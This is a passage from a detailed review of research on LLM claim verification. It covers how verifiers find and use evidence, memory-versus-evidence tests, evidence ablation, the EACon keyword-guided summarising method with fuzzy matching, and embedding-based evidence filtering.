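The controllers had room to help on the full collections but recovered little of the loss. In a rerun to reduce random variation, the simplest controller gained between one and four points. The controller that wrote questions changed the passages for about four in five claims, but it corrected 21 verdicts and made 19 correct ones wrong. The agent used eight to eleven calls per claim and delivered complete gold evidence less often than a single search did. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, it scored 1.5 points lower than the single search, a difference that could be due to chance.

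Small differences between these systems mean little. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated the single search on the small collections, the verifier received identical requests and still changed its verdict on 20 of the 293 claims. They had also used the 293 claims while developing the system, and they tested the controllers with only one small model.

### Finding the evidence and using it

In question answering, Banerjee and colleagues made a similar distinction between having access to the evidence and using it by asking models to cite the lines behind their answers. They also compared two ways of supplying news articles. In one, a search chose short extracts from 609 articles, and in the other, the model read every article it needed along with 20 others, about 241,000 characters in total. For questions that depended on several facts, the search found at least one relevant extract far more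 reliably than it found all of them. They conclude that the search limited performance more than the models' reading did. But the test had only 50 questions, and the search had to cover many more articles than the model had to read.

In *Beyond the Needle's Illusion*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) scored access separately by asking systems to name the documents that contain the answer. They used 483 questions and included near misses, which are documents that closely match a question but have, for example, the wrong year. The search model Qwen3-Embedding-8B placed 93.0% of the necessary documents in its top ten results with collections of 64,000 tokens, but only 68.2% with 326 million tokens. For questions that needed several documents, the share for which it found all of them fell from 80.0% to 30.4%.

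Lin and colleagues attribute such losses mainly to similar documents rather than to length. But a larger collection contains more similar documents as well as more text overall, so these search results don't separate the two effects. They do add to the evidence from HOVER that a search often finds only some of the facts that a claim links together.

### Does the model answer from memory?

A verifier can have the decisive fact and not use it because it already has an answer. No model could know the opening date of the Aldermoor Bridge from training, but Claude Opus 4.8 correctly judged 81.0% of real AVeriTeC claims without evidence. So many of its correct verdicts with gold evidence may have depended little on that evidence. Some of the 81.0% may also come from hints in the claims' wording, or from a tendency to answer "refuted" on a dataset where most claims are false.

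Conflicts between memory and evidence are more informative. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) first asked seven models about each claim several times without evidence. They counted a verdict as confident if the model gave it every time. They then gave the model true evidence if its verdict had been wrong and false evidence if its verdict had been right. The table shows how often this evidence changed confident verdicts in five of the models.

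| Model | True evidence corrected a wrong verdict | False evidence overturned a right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 41% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30% | 49% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 60% |
| Llama3-8B | 31% | 70% |

All of these models kept most of their confident errors even when given contrary evidence. Resistance to evidence can't fully explain this, because false evidence often changed their answers. Llama3-8B abandoned a right answer more than twice as often as a wrong one.

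The way Sun and colleagues made the evidence may account for part of this difference. They used GPT-4o to create false evidence by altering the true evidence, either replacing key names and other details or contradicting its general meaning. The altered version may bear more directly on the claim than the original does. Claims that a model gets confidently wrong may also be inherently harder to judge.

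When given evidence about events after their training, Llama3-8B corrected 95% of its confident errors, while Microsoft's Phi-4 corrected 24%. But every claim in this test was true, so a verifier that accepted any claim resembling the evidence would have scored just as well as one that read the evidence carefully. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model used the decisive fact.

### Taking the evidence away

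Another test of memory is to remove the evidence and see whether the verdict changes. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked models for a verdict and the sentences it rested on. They deleted those sentences, asked again, and repeated the process four times. A verifier that depends on the evidence should switch to "not enough information" once nothing relevant is left.

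The table gives the results on FEVER. The last two columns show how much of its original accuracy each verifier kept, so a low figure is better.

| Verifier | Accuracy with all the evidence | Kept after one removal | Kept after four removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 56% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 45% | 22% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83.2% | 33% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 25% | 2% |
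| Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 89% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with the proposed training | 95.7% | 1% | 0% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that untuned models rely more on memory than on the evidence, but their results don't support this for all four models. A model can reasonably keep its verdict after one sentence it cited is removed, because another sentence may also settle the claim, or because the model may have cited the wrong sentence and the decisive one remains. After four removals, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen-2.5-32B had lost nearly all their accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B kept about a third of its accuracy, which is harder to explain without memory or hints in the claim's wording.

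Ordinary fine-tuning produced the most accurate verifier in the table, but also one of the least dependent on evidence. Deng and colleagues had excluded claims labelled "not enough information", so this verifier was trained only on claims that could be decided, always with the evidence present. Nothing in that training taught it to abstain. Aarnes and Setty found a similar problem in their tests with altered numbers, where a model trained on one-sided examples accepted false claims that it had previously rejected.

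To test more directly whether the model was relying on memory, Deng and colleagues compared its internal state as they removed evidence with its state when given only the claim. On three of four datasets, the untuned Llama model's state moved towards the claim-only state. This is consistent with the model relying more on memory, but some movement would be expected anyway, because an input with less evidence is more like an input with none.

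### Training a verifier to depend on the evidence

Deng and colleagues propose a training method called REAL, which uses each claim twice. The first version includes the gold evidence, and the model learns to give the correct verdict and cite the right sentences. The second leaves out the gold evidence but keeps the surrounding text, and the model learns to answer "not enough information" and cite nothing. In the bridge example, the second version would be the encyclopedia article without the sentence about the ferry company.

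Deleting sentences to create examples with missing evidence only works if those sentences are the only ones that settle the claim. Otherwise the verifier learns to abstain even when it has enough evidence. Because annotators often miss valid evidence, Deng and colleagues used three other models to find more and added the sentences that most of them chose. This step mainly helped the verifier cite the right evidence, while training on the examples with missing evidence made its verdicts depend on the evidence.

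The effect carried over to claims about science, the climate and COVID-19, although the training used only FEVER. After one removal, the trained verifier lost between 92% and 96% of its accuracy on those datasets. But on Climate-FEVER, its accuracy with all the evidence was 74.9%, compared with 84.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. A verifier trained to abstain when evidence is missing may also abstain when the evidence is present but not fully explicit, as the verifier in the tracing study sometimes did. Because the tests excluded claims labelled "not enough information", they don't show whether REAL would prevent hasty verdicts when a search returns related but inconclusive passages.

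Sun and colleagues propose a method that needs no training. The model is asked several times with the evidence and several times without it, and the consistency of each set of answers is used to choose which set to trust. When half the evidence was true and half false, accuracy ranged from 57% to 63% across six models, while random guessing between the two possible verdicts would average 50%.

### How the findings fit together

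The studies disagree about where errors come from mainly because they gave their verifiers different evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues found both patterns in a single system. Among errors on claims that had gold evidence, the verifier had all of that evidence in 56 of 62 (90%) with small collections, but in at most 20 of 90 (22%) with full collections. In 37 of the other errors with full collections, some of the gold evidence was missing from the collection, and in 28 the search failed to find it.

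Better retrieval is therefore the obvious remedy for the missing evidence in AVeriTeC and for many of the health claims. It would not fix the Labor Day error, and it may not stop a verifier from deciding too readily when Wikipedia contains related text but no answer. The model's memory makes both kinds of failure harder to diagnose, because it can produce a correct verdict after a failed search or a wrong verdict after a successful one.

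None of these comparisons covers the case of a decisive fact buried in a long text. Pavlíček and colleagues limited the evidence to 16,000 characters, or roughly 4,000 tokens. The llama article experiment did cover that case, and it showed that accuracy depends on where the evidence is.

Gong and colleagues' experiments fall between these conditions. Their verifiers always received gold evidence but could answer only "true" or "false". A model that couldn't determine whether a science-fiction film can also be horror would still have had to pick one. If it picked "true", its error would have looked the same as one caused by comparing overall meaning.

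## How does keyword-guided summarising work, and what did it gain?

Keyword-guided summarising restates each passage of evidence in a sentence or so about selected keywords from the claim, so that the verifier doesn't have to find the decisive fact in a long paragraph. Gong and colleagues combined it with claim splitting in EACon (Evidence Abstraction and Claim Deconstruction). Models scored higher with EACon than without it, but in the experiments that separate the effects of the two techniques, claim splitting mostly helped more than summarising.

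### From the claim to the verdict

Steps 2 and 4 below need only ordinary code. A language model does the rest.

1. The model lists the keywords of the claim: its important nouns, verbs and phrases.
2. For each passage of evidence, a matching program keeps the keywords that resemble something in the passage.
3. If a passage has at least two of these keywords, the model summarises it, including only facts directly related to them. Passages with fewer than two get no summary.
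4. EACon adds the summaries to the original passages.
5. The model splits the claim into statements that can each stand alone.
6. The model reads the passages and summaries and answers yes or no to each statement. EACon calls the claim true only if every answer is yes.

The method uses at least two keywords, on the idea that a useful fact usually connects two things, such as a bridge and a date. Asking the model directly whether a claim is true takes one call, while this method can take nine for a claim with three parts and four passages of evidence: one for the keywords, four for the summaries, one for splitting the claim and three for the answers.

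For the claim that the Aldermoor Bridge, designed by Ruth Callan, opened in 1987, the keywords might be "Aldermoor Bridge", "designed", "Ruth Callan", "opened" and "1987". A good summary of the paragraph about the ferry company would be "The Aldermoor Bridge, designed by Ruth Callan, opened in 1978." The claim would split into "Ruth Callan designed the Aldermoor Bridge" and "The Aldermoor Bridge opened in 1987". The model should answer yes about the designer and no about the date, which makes the claim false.

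The summary should help a verifier that can't locate the date. Splitting the claim is aimed more at a verifier that judges by resemblance, because the wrong year is one detail among several correct ones in the full claim and about half the content of the short statement. But neither technique forces the verifier to compare the years.

EACon gives the verifier the summaries along with all the original text. Gong and colleagues present the summaries as a way to deal with noise, but adding them removes none of it and gives the verifier more to read. If the summaries help, it must be because they repeat the important facts in a shorter form. Recitation helped Du and colleagues' models in a similar way, although those models then worked from the recitation alone.

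### Why the summariser sees keywords and not the claim

Gong and colleagues guide the summary with a list of keywords instead of showing the model the claim and asking it to summarise whatever is relevant. Many claims are false, and a model that has just read a false claim may write a summary that agrees with it. A list of keywords should be less misleading because it contains no statement for the summary to agree with.

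One example in the prompts is a false claim that Spam, the tinned meat, is never used to make a popular snack in Hawaii. The keywords include "spam", "used", "popular snack" and "Hawaii", but not "never", so the word that makes the claim false is lost before the model starts summarising. The matching passage describes Spam musubi, a slice of grilled Spam on a block of rice.

The summary paired with this example is "Spam is popular snack and lunch food in Hawaii." According to the passage, the snack is Spam musubi, and Spam is only an ingredient. The difference is harmless here, but a claim could be false because of such a detail, and the example teaches the model to leave it out.

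Using keywords also doesn't help when the false part of the claim is a keyword. Gong and colleagues write that keywords capture the essence of a claim "without introducing any biases from the claim itself". That is true for a word like "never", which is not kept as a keyword, but a false year like "1987" is kept, and the summariser is then told to look for it.

A related problem arose when the summariser received every keyword. If the passage contained nothing about some of them, the summariser could invent a connection. The matching program is meant to prevent this by removing keywords with no counterpart in the passage.

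The closing instructions in two of the published prompts seem to have been swapped. The keyword prompt ends by asking for a summary, and the summary prompt ends by asking for key components. The examples in each prompt would probably still have shown the model what to do, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess at part of the wording.

### Fuzzy matching

The matching program uses fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two pieces of text are instead of requiring them to be identical. For passage *e*ᵢ, EACon keeps the keywords

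*S*ᵢ = { *k*ⱼ : partial_ratio(*k*ⱼ, *e*ᵢ) > *t*₁ or token_set_ratio(*k*ⱼ, *e*ᵢ) > *t*₂ },

where *k*ⱼ is a keyword from the claim and *t*₁ and *t*₂ are thresholds. Gong and colleagues set both thresholds to 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, so as not to lose useful keywords, and report no tests of other values.

Both functions build on a simpler score, 100 × 2*M*/*T*, where *M* is the number of characters that match in order and *T* is the total number of characters in the two texts. In an example from the documentation for RapidFuzz, a text-matching package, "this is a test" scores 96.6 against "this is a test!" because 14 characters match and the two texts have 29 characters in total.

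The function partial_ratio finds the part of the longer text that best matches the shorter one and scores only that part, so a keyword that appears word for word in a passage should score 100 however long the passage is. The function token_set_ratio compares sets of whole words and ignores their order, so "Callan, Ruth" would match "Ruth Callan". It scores 100 whenever one text contains all the words of the other.

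The table shows partial_ratio applied to the paragraph about the ferry company, with two variations on the original example. For these single words, token_set_ratio does not change any of the outcomes.

| Keyword | Closest match in the paragraph | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "opened" | "opened" | 100 | Kept |
| "1987" | "1978" | 75 | Kept |
| "1987", if the bridge had opened in 1965 | "1965" | 50 | Dropped |
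| "inaugurated", if the claim used this word for "opened" | "nearer the" (among others) | 45 | Dropped |

"1987" scores 75 against "1978" because three of the four digits match in order, which gives 2 × 3 / (4 + 4). A year with only two matching digits scores 50 and falls below the threshold. The program therefore tends to keep a wrong year only when it looks like the right one.

Keeping "1987" as a keyword signals that a year matters, which makes the summariser more likely to include the date from the clause about the ferry company. If the summary gives that date as 1978, the decisive fact is easy to see. But the summariser may instead copy the wrong year, "1987", from the keywords. The verifier then gets a summary that confirms the false claim, next to an original passage that contradicts it only in passing. Gong and colleagues introduced matching to stop keywords from prompting unsupported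 content, but it lets through the wrong numbers that are easiest to confuse with the right ones.

Dropping "inaugurated" instead leaves the bridge, its designer and the year as keywords, so the summary may include who designed the bridge but omit when it opened. The verifier can still find the date in the original text, but without the summary's help. If a passage has only one other keyword, EACon doesn't summarise it.

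Short keywords can also match by accident. In the Spam example, the keyword "used" scores 75 against the passage because it shares the letters "sed" with "composed". The hand-written example leaves "used" out of the selected keywords, but the formula would have kept it.

The results can also depend on which version of the software is installed. In *Possible bug for partial_ratio?*, EdgarMCR (2022) reported that partial_ratio gave "one two" a score of only 57, below EACon's threshold, against a long passage that contained exactly those words. Another developer traced the error to the way the package used a separate library. EACon would still have kept the keyword, because token_set_ratio gives 100 when all the words are present, but it could have lost a near match such as "1987" and "1978", for which it relies on partial_ratio. EdgarMCR found that RapidFuzz gave the correct result, and SeatGeek's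 current version of the package requires RapidFuzz. Gong and colleagues don't state which version of the package they used.

### Stricter and looser matching

More recent work suggests ways to reduce both kinds of matching error, though in other tasks. *Adaptive Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) extracts keywords from a question and from a model's first attempt at an answer, then adds synonyms from a curated database. A synonym list that linked "inaugurated" to "opened" would solve the paraphrase problem but would not help with wrong numbers.

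Exact matching may be safer for numbers. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a program that traces numbers in AI-written papers to their sources by exact word overlap, which helps it tell a standard deviation from a mean. When both this program and a Claude Opus 5.5 verifier accepted a claim, they were right in 51 of 52 cases. But requiring both to agree found only 54% of the traceable claims, while the verifier alone found 97% at a precision of 0.89. In EACon, an exact rule for numbers would drop "1987" from the keywords, but "opened" could still lead the summariser to the date.

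The summary can also be checked after the model has written it. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system for judging whether research papers are new, checks the quotations a model produces by applying the 2*M*/*T* formula to whole words and accepting anything above 0.6. This would catch a wholly invented sentence but not a wrong date. "The Aldermoor Bridge opened in 1987" shares five of its six words with "The Aldermoor Bridge opened in 1978", so it scores 0.83 and passes.

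### The main results

The table gives macro-F1 on gold evidence for Vicuna-13B and Mixtral-8x7B, the two models Gong and colleagues used. It covers HOVER claims that link two, three or four facts, and the text-only part of FEVEROUS. "Direct" means asking the model whether the claim is true, and "with examples" means showing it solved cases first. ProgramFC is an earlier system in which a model writes a short program of checking steps and then carries them out.

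| Model and method | HOVER, two facts | HOVER, three facts | HOVER, four facts | FEVEROUS, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, direct | 64.08 | 64.63 | 59.59 | 81.69 |
| Vicuna, with examples | 63.02 | 62.18 | 56.81 | 78.65 |
| Vicuna, ProgramFC | 66.07 | 60.35 | 56.74 | 87.51 |
| Vicuna, EACon | 68.55 | 66.43 | 63.42 | 89.37 |
| Mixtral, direct | 67.86 | 64.03 | 62.09 | 85.06 |
| Mixtral, with examples | 66.59 | 63.59 | 62.55 | 88.49 |
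| Mixtral, ProgramFC | 59.97 | 61.75 | 59.82 | 81.76 |
| Mixtral, EACon | 73.17 | 69.40 | 67.78 | 89.52 |
| DeBERTaV3, fine-tuned | 77.22 | 65.98 | 60.49 | 91.98 |

EACon scored higher than asking the model directly in all eight comparisons, by 1.80 to 7.68 points with Vicuna and by 4.46 to 5.69 with Mixtral. The gains are smaller against the best alternative for each model. On FEVEROUS, for example, Mixtral scored only 1.03 points higher with EACon than with a few solved examples.

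DeBERTaV3, a much smaller model fine-tuned on FEVER and four natural language inference datasets, beat both versions of EACon on the two-fact claims and on FEVEROUS. It came within half a point of Vicuna with EACon on the three-fact claims. EACon had a clear advantage only on the four-fact claims and, with Mixtral, on the three-fact ones. So for simpler claims, training a small model on the task worked better than adding summaries and claim splitting to a large one.

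The improvement on claims with more facts could mean that EACon helps with noise, since these claims come with more evidence, or equally that splitting claims helps when they have more parts. The number of facts and the amount of text rise together in HOVER, so the main results don't show which explanation is right.

### Which part of EACon produced the gain?

Gong and colleagues ran an ablation, removing components one at a time to find out what each contributed. They did this only with Vicuna as the verifier and almost entirely on HOVER, so there is no such breakdown for Mixtral as the verifier or for Vicuna's gain of 7.68 points on FEVEROUS.

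| Version of EACon with Vicuna | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither summaries nor splitting | 64.08 | 64.63 | 59.59 |
| Summaries only | 64.25 | 64.98 | 61.52 |
| Splitting only | 66.90 | 65.61 | 62.46 |
| Both (the full system) | 68.55 | 66.43 | 63.42 |
| Both, without the original text | 65.80 | 65.56 | 60.17 |
| Both, summaries guided by the claim | 64.62 | 63.97 | 60.48 |
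| Both, summaries guided by all the keywords | 63.74 | 63.73 | 62.78 |

Used alone, the summaries raised macro-F1 by 0.17, 0.35 and 1.93 points on claims involving two, three and four facts. If accuracy rose by the same amounts, that would mean about two more correct verdicts out of 1,126, six out of 1,835 and twenty out of 1,039. Splitting the claims without the summaries added 2.82, 0.98 and 2.87 points. Adding summaries to splitting gained a further 1.65, 0.82 and 0.96 points.

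The version that replaced the passages with summaries scored 1.10, 0.05 and 2.29 points lower than splitting alone on the three sets, though the 0.05 difference is negligible. This suggests that irrelevant text was not the main cause of the errors, because removing the original passages should then have helped most. Gong and colleagues suggest that the summaries miss details that are hard to identify. This version also drops passages with fewer than two matching keywords, and a claim that links four facts can fail if any one of them is missing.

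This result shows that Vicuna gained no more from reading less text than it lost through missing or inaccurate details in the summaries. Irrelevant text could still be harmful, since Vicuna's summaries were probably far from perfect and a perfect summary might have improved the scores.

One version of the system used the claim instead of keywords to guide the summaries, which tests the argument for using keywords. In every set, it scored below splitting alone and between 2.46 and 3.93 points below the full system. On the three-fact claims, it also scored below the version with neither summaries nor splitting. The verifier still had all the original text, so the summaries must have done harm, perhaps by repeating false parts of the claim. That fits Gong and colleagues' argument, but they didn't report how often a summary contained a false statement from the claim.

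Sun, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate*, got the opposite result with retrieved evidence, so showing the summariser the claim isn't always harmful. Their system has a model condense the search results after seeing the claim, then replaces the results with the condensed version. Omitting this step lowered macro-F1 by 3.18 to 3.69 points on HOVER and by 2.14 on FEVEROUS. Search results contain much more irrelevant text than gold evidence does, which may make condensing them worthwhile even if showing the model the claim causes some errors. They also used a different model, which may have affected the result.

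Giving the summariser every keyword lowered the full system's score by 4.81, 2.70 and 0.64 points. So matching seems to have mattered most on the two-fact claims, where the system without it did slightly worse than the plain model.

Using a stronger model to write the summaries produced mixed results. When Mixtral wrote the summaries and Vicuna gave the verdicts, the summaries alone added 4.31 points on the four-fact claims, more than splitting did, but lowered the score by 0.09 points on the two-fact claims. When the claims were also split, Mixtral's summaries did better than Vicuna's on the three- and four-fact claims but 2.30 points worse on the two-fact claims. A stronger model may write more accurate summaries, but it may also do some of the reasoning that the weaker verifier would otherwise get wrong, so the 4.31-point gain isn't clear evidence that the problem was noise.

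### Why might splitting have helped?

The summaries had little chance to help Vicuna locate facts in this experiment, because gold evidence is usually short. Splitting helped more than the summaries did, but that is weak evidence that Vicuna's main problem was judging by resemblance rather than locating the fact.

Splitting claims into parts may also raise macro-F1 without making the verifier better at detecting errors. EACon rejects a claim if the verifier rejects any part of it, so claims with more parts are more likely to be rejected. Suppose that half the claims are true, and that a verifier accepts 95% of the true claims and 70% of the false ones. Its accuracy is 62.5% and its macro-F1 is 58.1. Suppose each claim is then split into three parts, with one false part in each false claim, and the verifier accepts 95% of the true parts and 70% of the false ones. It will now accept 86% of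 true claims and 63% of false ones. Accuracy falls to 61.3%, but macro-F1 rises to 58.8 because the verdicts are more evenly split between acceptance and rejection.

This effect is too small to explain most of the improvement Gong and colleagues found. With equal numbers of true and false claims and starting scores like Vicuna's, random extra rejections could raise macro-F1 by less than one point. The gains of 2.82 and 2.87 points therefore suggest that Vicuna did judge some of the shorter statements more accurately. Counts of true claims rejected and false claims accepted would have shown whether it did, but the paper reports only macro-F1.

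A correct verdict on a false claim doesn't prove that the verifier found the error. If Vicuna wrongly decided that Callan didn't design the bridge and then accepted the incorrect opening date of 1987, EACon would still call the claim false and get full credit. In *STRIVE*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the same weakness in training, where faulty reasoning often leads to the correct verdict because there are only two to choose from.

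### The effect of repeating the claim

Adding the full claim to the final question, a small change, affected the scores more than the summaries did. EACon uses this question to check whether a statement is true. Gong and colleagues included the full claim for HOVER but not for FEVEROUS. The table shows Vicuna's macro-F1 with and without it.

| | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts | FEVEROUS, text only |
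|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, no EACon | 64.08 | 64.63 | 59.59 | 81.69 |
| EACon with the full claim | 68.55 | 66.43 | 63.42 | 82.53 |
| EACon without the full claim | 68.37 | 62.57 | 55.70 | 89.37 |

The reminder raised the score by 7.72 points on the four-fact claims and lowered it by 6.84 on FEVEROUS. Gong and colleagues explain that splitting a claim can remove necessary context. For example, splitting a claim about a coach who worked with the Seattle Seahawks may produce the statement "The coach was an employee of the Cleveland Browns", which no longer identifies the coach. FEVEROUS claims are simpler, so their parts are more likely to make sense alone.

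The explanation is reasonable, but for each dataset the main results use whichever setting scored better on those same claims. If EACon had always included the full claim, Vicuna's gain on FEVEROUS would have been 0.84 points instead of 7.68. If EACon had never included the full claim, it would have done worse than the direct question on both the three-fact and four-fact claims. Someone using the system on new claims would have to choose a setting without knowing which works better, and might gain much less.

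### Could the gains be due to chance?

Gong and colleagues report no significance tests and no variation between runs. Repeated runs would probably have given similar scores, because they used a low temperature, which makes a model's answers less random. But a different sample of claims might have given different scores.

A rough calculation suggests that the gains from adding summaries to the splitting-only version are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the summaries changed whether the verdict was correct for one claim in ten, and macro-F1 is treated as accuracy, a significant gain would have to be about 1.9 points on the two-fact claims (the actual gain was 1.65), 1.4 on the three-fact claims (actual 0.82) and 1.9 on the four-fact claims (actual 0.96).

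All three differences are positive, however, and they average about 1.1 points over 4,000 claims. That average would be just significant if the summaries changed one verdict in ten, but not if they changed one in five, and the paper doesn't report how many changed. The full system's gains over the direct question are larger, and it is unlikely that all eight arose by chance, even if the choice of prompt inflated some of them.

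*STRIVE* provides another comparison because it uses the same datasets and does report variation. Its margins range from ±0.44 points on FEVEROUS to ±1.27 on the four-fact claims. *STRIVE* fine-tunes its model, which adds randomness, so these margins may overstate the variation in EACon. But they are about as large as the gain from adding summaries to splitting.

### What the experiments leave out

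Gong and colleagues used only gold evidence, so EACon never had to summarise a passage about the wrong thing. With search results, it often would. An article about another of Callan's bridges that did open in 1987 would match "designed", "Ruth Callan", "opened" and "1987" exactly, so all four keywords would go to the summariser. EACon might then give the verifier a summary saying that a bridge by Ruth Callan opened in 1987. The right paragraph matches "1987" less well than this distractor does. Keyword matching favours passages that resemble the claim, and distractors are misleading because they resemble it.

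The experiments also don't vary passage length or measure resemblance, so they can't show whether summaries become more useful as the surrounding text grows, or whether splitting mainly helps with claims that are wrong in one detail.

Vicuna and Mixtral are also old models. A current model might write summaries that keep every important detail, or it might read the original passages well enough that summaries don't help. The second possibility is plausible when the evidence is short, given Claude Opus 5.5's high recall in *Beyond fabrication*, but tracing numbers to sources is a different task from checking claims.

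### Later systems

No one appears to have published a replication of EACon or a test of its keyword-guided summaries on a current model. Later systems for the same datasets have mostly kept claim splitting but replaced the summaries.

*STRIVE* is the most informative case because Haisong Gong led both it and EACon. It fine-tunes Llama-3-8B to split a claim, identify who or what each part refers to, and cite the evidence for each step, but it doesn't use keyword summaries. Removing the splitting lowered macro-F1 by 2.44, 3.14 and 4.47 points on two-, three- and four-fact claims, while removing the citations lowered it by no more than 1.08. The paper cites EACon's results as evidence that splitting works, but doesn't compare the two systems.

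*BiDeV* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaced vague descriptions in the claim with names, split the claim, and filtered out paragraphs irrelevant to each question or part. The table compares the three systems' macro-F1 on gold evidence.

| System | Models | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts | FEVEROUS, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EACon | Mixtral-8x7B | 73.17 | 69.40 | 67.78 | 89.52 |
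| STRIVE | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 76.13 | 70.50 | 68.50 | 91.91 |
| BiDeV | GPT-3.5 and FLAN-T5 (3B) | 77.59 | 69.91 | 70.63 | 92.39 |

Both later systems, which don't use keyword summaries, scored higher than EACon on all four sets. This shows that the summaries aren't necessary for scores at this level, but not that they are a worse technique, since the models and training also differ. Liu and colleagues tested whether their improvements over other systems were significant by resampling the claims, but they resampled only ten times and didn't include EACon in the comparison.

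A more recent system, *ReflectFact* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), also asks for exact quotations in some cases. The model answers each question with and without the evidence. If the two answers agree, the model may have relied on memory, so it has to answer again and quote the passage that supports its answer. On HOVER and a similar dataset, the full system beat the best of ten alternatives by 3.32% and 2.78% in macro-F1. Quoting word for word prevents errors that a summary can introduce, such as changing 1978 to 1987, but the model may still quote the wrong sentence.

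Zhao and colleagues also show how preparing a claim can remove the detail that needs checking. In their example, a system replaces the description "a 2017 American black comedy crime film" with the title *War Dogs*. The film came out in a different year, so the description was wrong, but the replacement removes the year before the verifier can check it.

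## Do other ways of shortening the evidence work?

Shortening the evidence can remove the year needed to check a claim, just as rewriting the claim can remove the wrong year before the verifier checks it. EACon shortens evidence with keyword-guided summaries. Other methods differ in how they choose what to keep and in whether they keep the original wording. The table shows how each could lose the decisive fact in the paragraph about the Aldermoor Bridge, which mentions only in passing that the bridge opened in 1978.

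| Method | What the verifier reads | How the date could get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting sentences or passages | Original wording, with gaps | The sentence about the ferry company looks irrelevant |
| Ranking by embedding | The passages closest to the claim in general meaning | Other passages resemble the claim more |
| Summarising each source | New wording | The summary omits the date or copies "1987" from the claim |
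| Deleting tokens | Fragments of the original | "1978" survives but "opened" does not |
| Reciting the evidence | Whatever the model quotes before it decides | The model quotes the wrong sentence |

### Ranking passages by embedding

An embedding is a vector that represents the general meaning of a text. An embedding model computes one for the claim and one for each passage, and a search system ranks the passages by how similar the vectors are. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

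similarity = (*c* · *e*) / (|*c*| |*e*|),

where *c* is the claim's vector and *e* is the passage's. The system can compute the passage vectors in advance, which makes searching fast. But it computes them without seeing the claim, so a single vector has to represent everything in the passage. The vector for the bridge paragraph mixes a bridge, a ferry company and an engineer's career, and the date has little influence on it.

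Such a filter selects evidence by overall semantic fit, which Gong and colleagues say is also what causes verifiers' errors. Errors at this earlier stage are harder to correct because the verifier never receives what the filter removed.

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested what embedding models respond to. They took Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked individual facts, turned the facts into questions, and built pairs of documents that differed in one respect. In four of the tests, both documents contained the answer. The models consistently preferred the document that:

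- consisted of the answer sentence alone, without the rest of the article
- had the answer sentence at the beginning instead of the end
- used the same form of a name as the question ("Seyhun", not "Houshang Seyhoun")
- mentioned the subject of the question more often.

Another test compared a document that contained the answer with one that only mentioned the subject. Most models preferred the one with the answer, but often less consistently than they preferred a short document or a matching name.

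In the hardest test, these preferences favored the document without the answer. One question was who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. The document with the answer includes a sentence naming Ubisoft as the publisher, but the sentences around it are about a town in Nigeria. The other document repeats the game's title and adds that it received mixed reviews. Eight models chose the document with the answer in only 0.4% to 8.0% of 250 such pairs, while guessing would have scored 50%.

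When Fayyaz and colleagues added a sentence with a wrong answer to the rival document, the search models ranked that document higher every time. Giving a language model that document lowered its performance by 34% compared with giving it no document.

These percentages don't show how often ordinary searches fail, because few real documents place a fact about a video game among sentences about a Nigerian town. Dragon+, a model that scored 1.2% in the hardest test, had a recall of 74% in its top ten results on a standard set of real questions. But the same biases could easily make a filter select the wrong sentences in claim checking. The sentence about the ferry company comes third in its paragraph, is mostly about something else and refers only to "the bridge". The opening sentence names the Aldermoor Bridge and would probably score higher, though it doesn't give the date. An article about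 another of Callan's bridges that did open in 1987 might score higher still.

Similarity is also a poor guide to whether a passage supports or contradicts a claim. *Exploring Semantic Filtering Heuristics For Efficient Claim Verification* (Upravitelev, Sahitaj and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tried to use it that way in FEVER-8, a fact-checking competition. For each AVeriTeC claim, the system kept the ten most similar groups of sentences. If the best match had a similarity below 0.82, the system labelled the claim "not enough information". If the variance of the ten similarities exceeded 0.0007, it labelled the evidence as conflicting, on the theory that passages for and against a claim would differ more in their similarity to it. A language model judged the remaining claims.

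The rule for missing information was right about one of the eight claims it decided, and the rule for conflicting evidence was right about two of 26, even though Upravitelev and colleagues had chosen both thresholds using the same claims. Removing the rules raised the system's score, which covers both the verdict and the evidence, from 0.572 to 0.608. "The Aldermoor Bridge opened in 1978" and "The Aldermoor Bridge opened in 1987" would have nearly the same similarity to a claim about when the bridge opened, although only one can support it.

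### Keeping whole passages

Selection can work better if the filter rates each passage by its relevance to the question. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* compares this approach with two alternatives, using Qwen2.5-7B. The filter, a model called a reranker, kept the five top-rated passages and discarded the rest. The first alternative gave Qwen every passage but put the most relevant ones last, next to the question. The second, LLMLingua-2, deletes individual tokens it rates as unimportant, without reference to the question.

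The table gives average accuracy on NoLiMa, whose questions share few words with the evidence, and on two tasks from RULER, a long-text benchmark. The averages cover texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens for NoLiMa and 4,000 to 64,000 tokens for RULER.

| Text given to the model | NoLiMa | RULER, questions needing one fact | RULER, finding every value for a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 28.5% | 79.6% | 83.5% |
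| Five best passages | 41.1% | 80.6% | 91.1% |
| All passages, reordered | 39.9% | 80.1% | 92.2% |
| Tokens deleted by LLMLingua-2 | 19.7% | 51.0% | 65.3% |

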